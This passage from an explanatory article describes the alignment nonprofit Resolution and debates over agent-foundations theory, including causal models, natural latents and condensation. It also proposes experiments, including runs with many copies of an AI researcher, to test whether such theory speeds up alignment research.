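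Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, welcomed Resolution's launch in *Import AI 461*, even though its founders call most of the AI companies' alignment work reactive. As of October 2026, Resolution appears to have published no staff numbers or research results. The founders acknowledge that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how deep learning works at the largest scale. They also warn that their hiring could worsen the shortage of experienced researchers elsewhere.

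### Borrowing a theory or building one

Developers want to know how an AI system represents the world. Richens and Everitt borrowed causal diagrams and proved that a sufficiently capable agent's choices reveal a causal model. They could rely on decades of earlier work, including precise definitions of intervention and conditional independence. But someone must first supply the diagram's variables, and the theorem doesn't establish whether the agent uses concepts that people would recognise.

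John Wentworth and David Lorell developed the concept of *natural latents* for this missing part. Suppose two people watch a bent coin land thousands of times. The coin's bias explains everything the flips have in common, and either half of the flips is enough to estimate the bias closely. Under conditions like these, a hidden variable that one person uses to explain the flips must translate into the other's, even if they describe it differently. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions for such a translation still work when they hold only approximately.

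Their concept fits the question better, but Levine calls it only "a first answer", and researchers have had much less time to test and criticize it than causal diagrams. It also leaves open whether the concepts in a real language model meet the conditions. Richens and Everitt got a theorem sooner by borrowing, but the theorem relied on an assumption that only the purpose-built concept addressed. The two strategies therefore work better together than the dispute suggests. Resolution's agent foundations team plans to continue with *condensation*, another purpose-built account of where an agent's concepts come from.

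### How to tell whether theory speeds up research

A tool's success doesn't show that the theory behind it saved time, because researchers might have found the tool anyway. A fair test would compare work that used the theory with work that didn't.

Resolution's claim about filtering would be fairly easy to test. Before running any experiments, researchers could write down which proposed methods the theory rules out, then test all the methods, including those. Suppose the theory rules out 150 of 200 proposals, and 10 of those work, along with 20 of the remaining 50. Testing only the remaining 50 would find 20 working methods in 50 experiments, while picking proposals at random would take about 133 experiments to find as many. But the theory would still slow researchers down if the theoretical work took longer than the 83 experiments it saved.

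Automated research also allows a comparison that was never practical with people. A laboratory could give many copies of an AI researcher the same problem and computing budget, instruct only half of them to use a particular theory, and count how many in each group solve it. All the copies would already know the theory from their training data, so the comparison would measure the effect of using the theory rather than of knowing it. The problem should have an answer that researchers can check without relying on the theory, such as which of two rules a network will follow on new inputs. Otherwise, the group using the theory could appear more successful just by doing well on the theory's own measurements.
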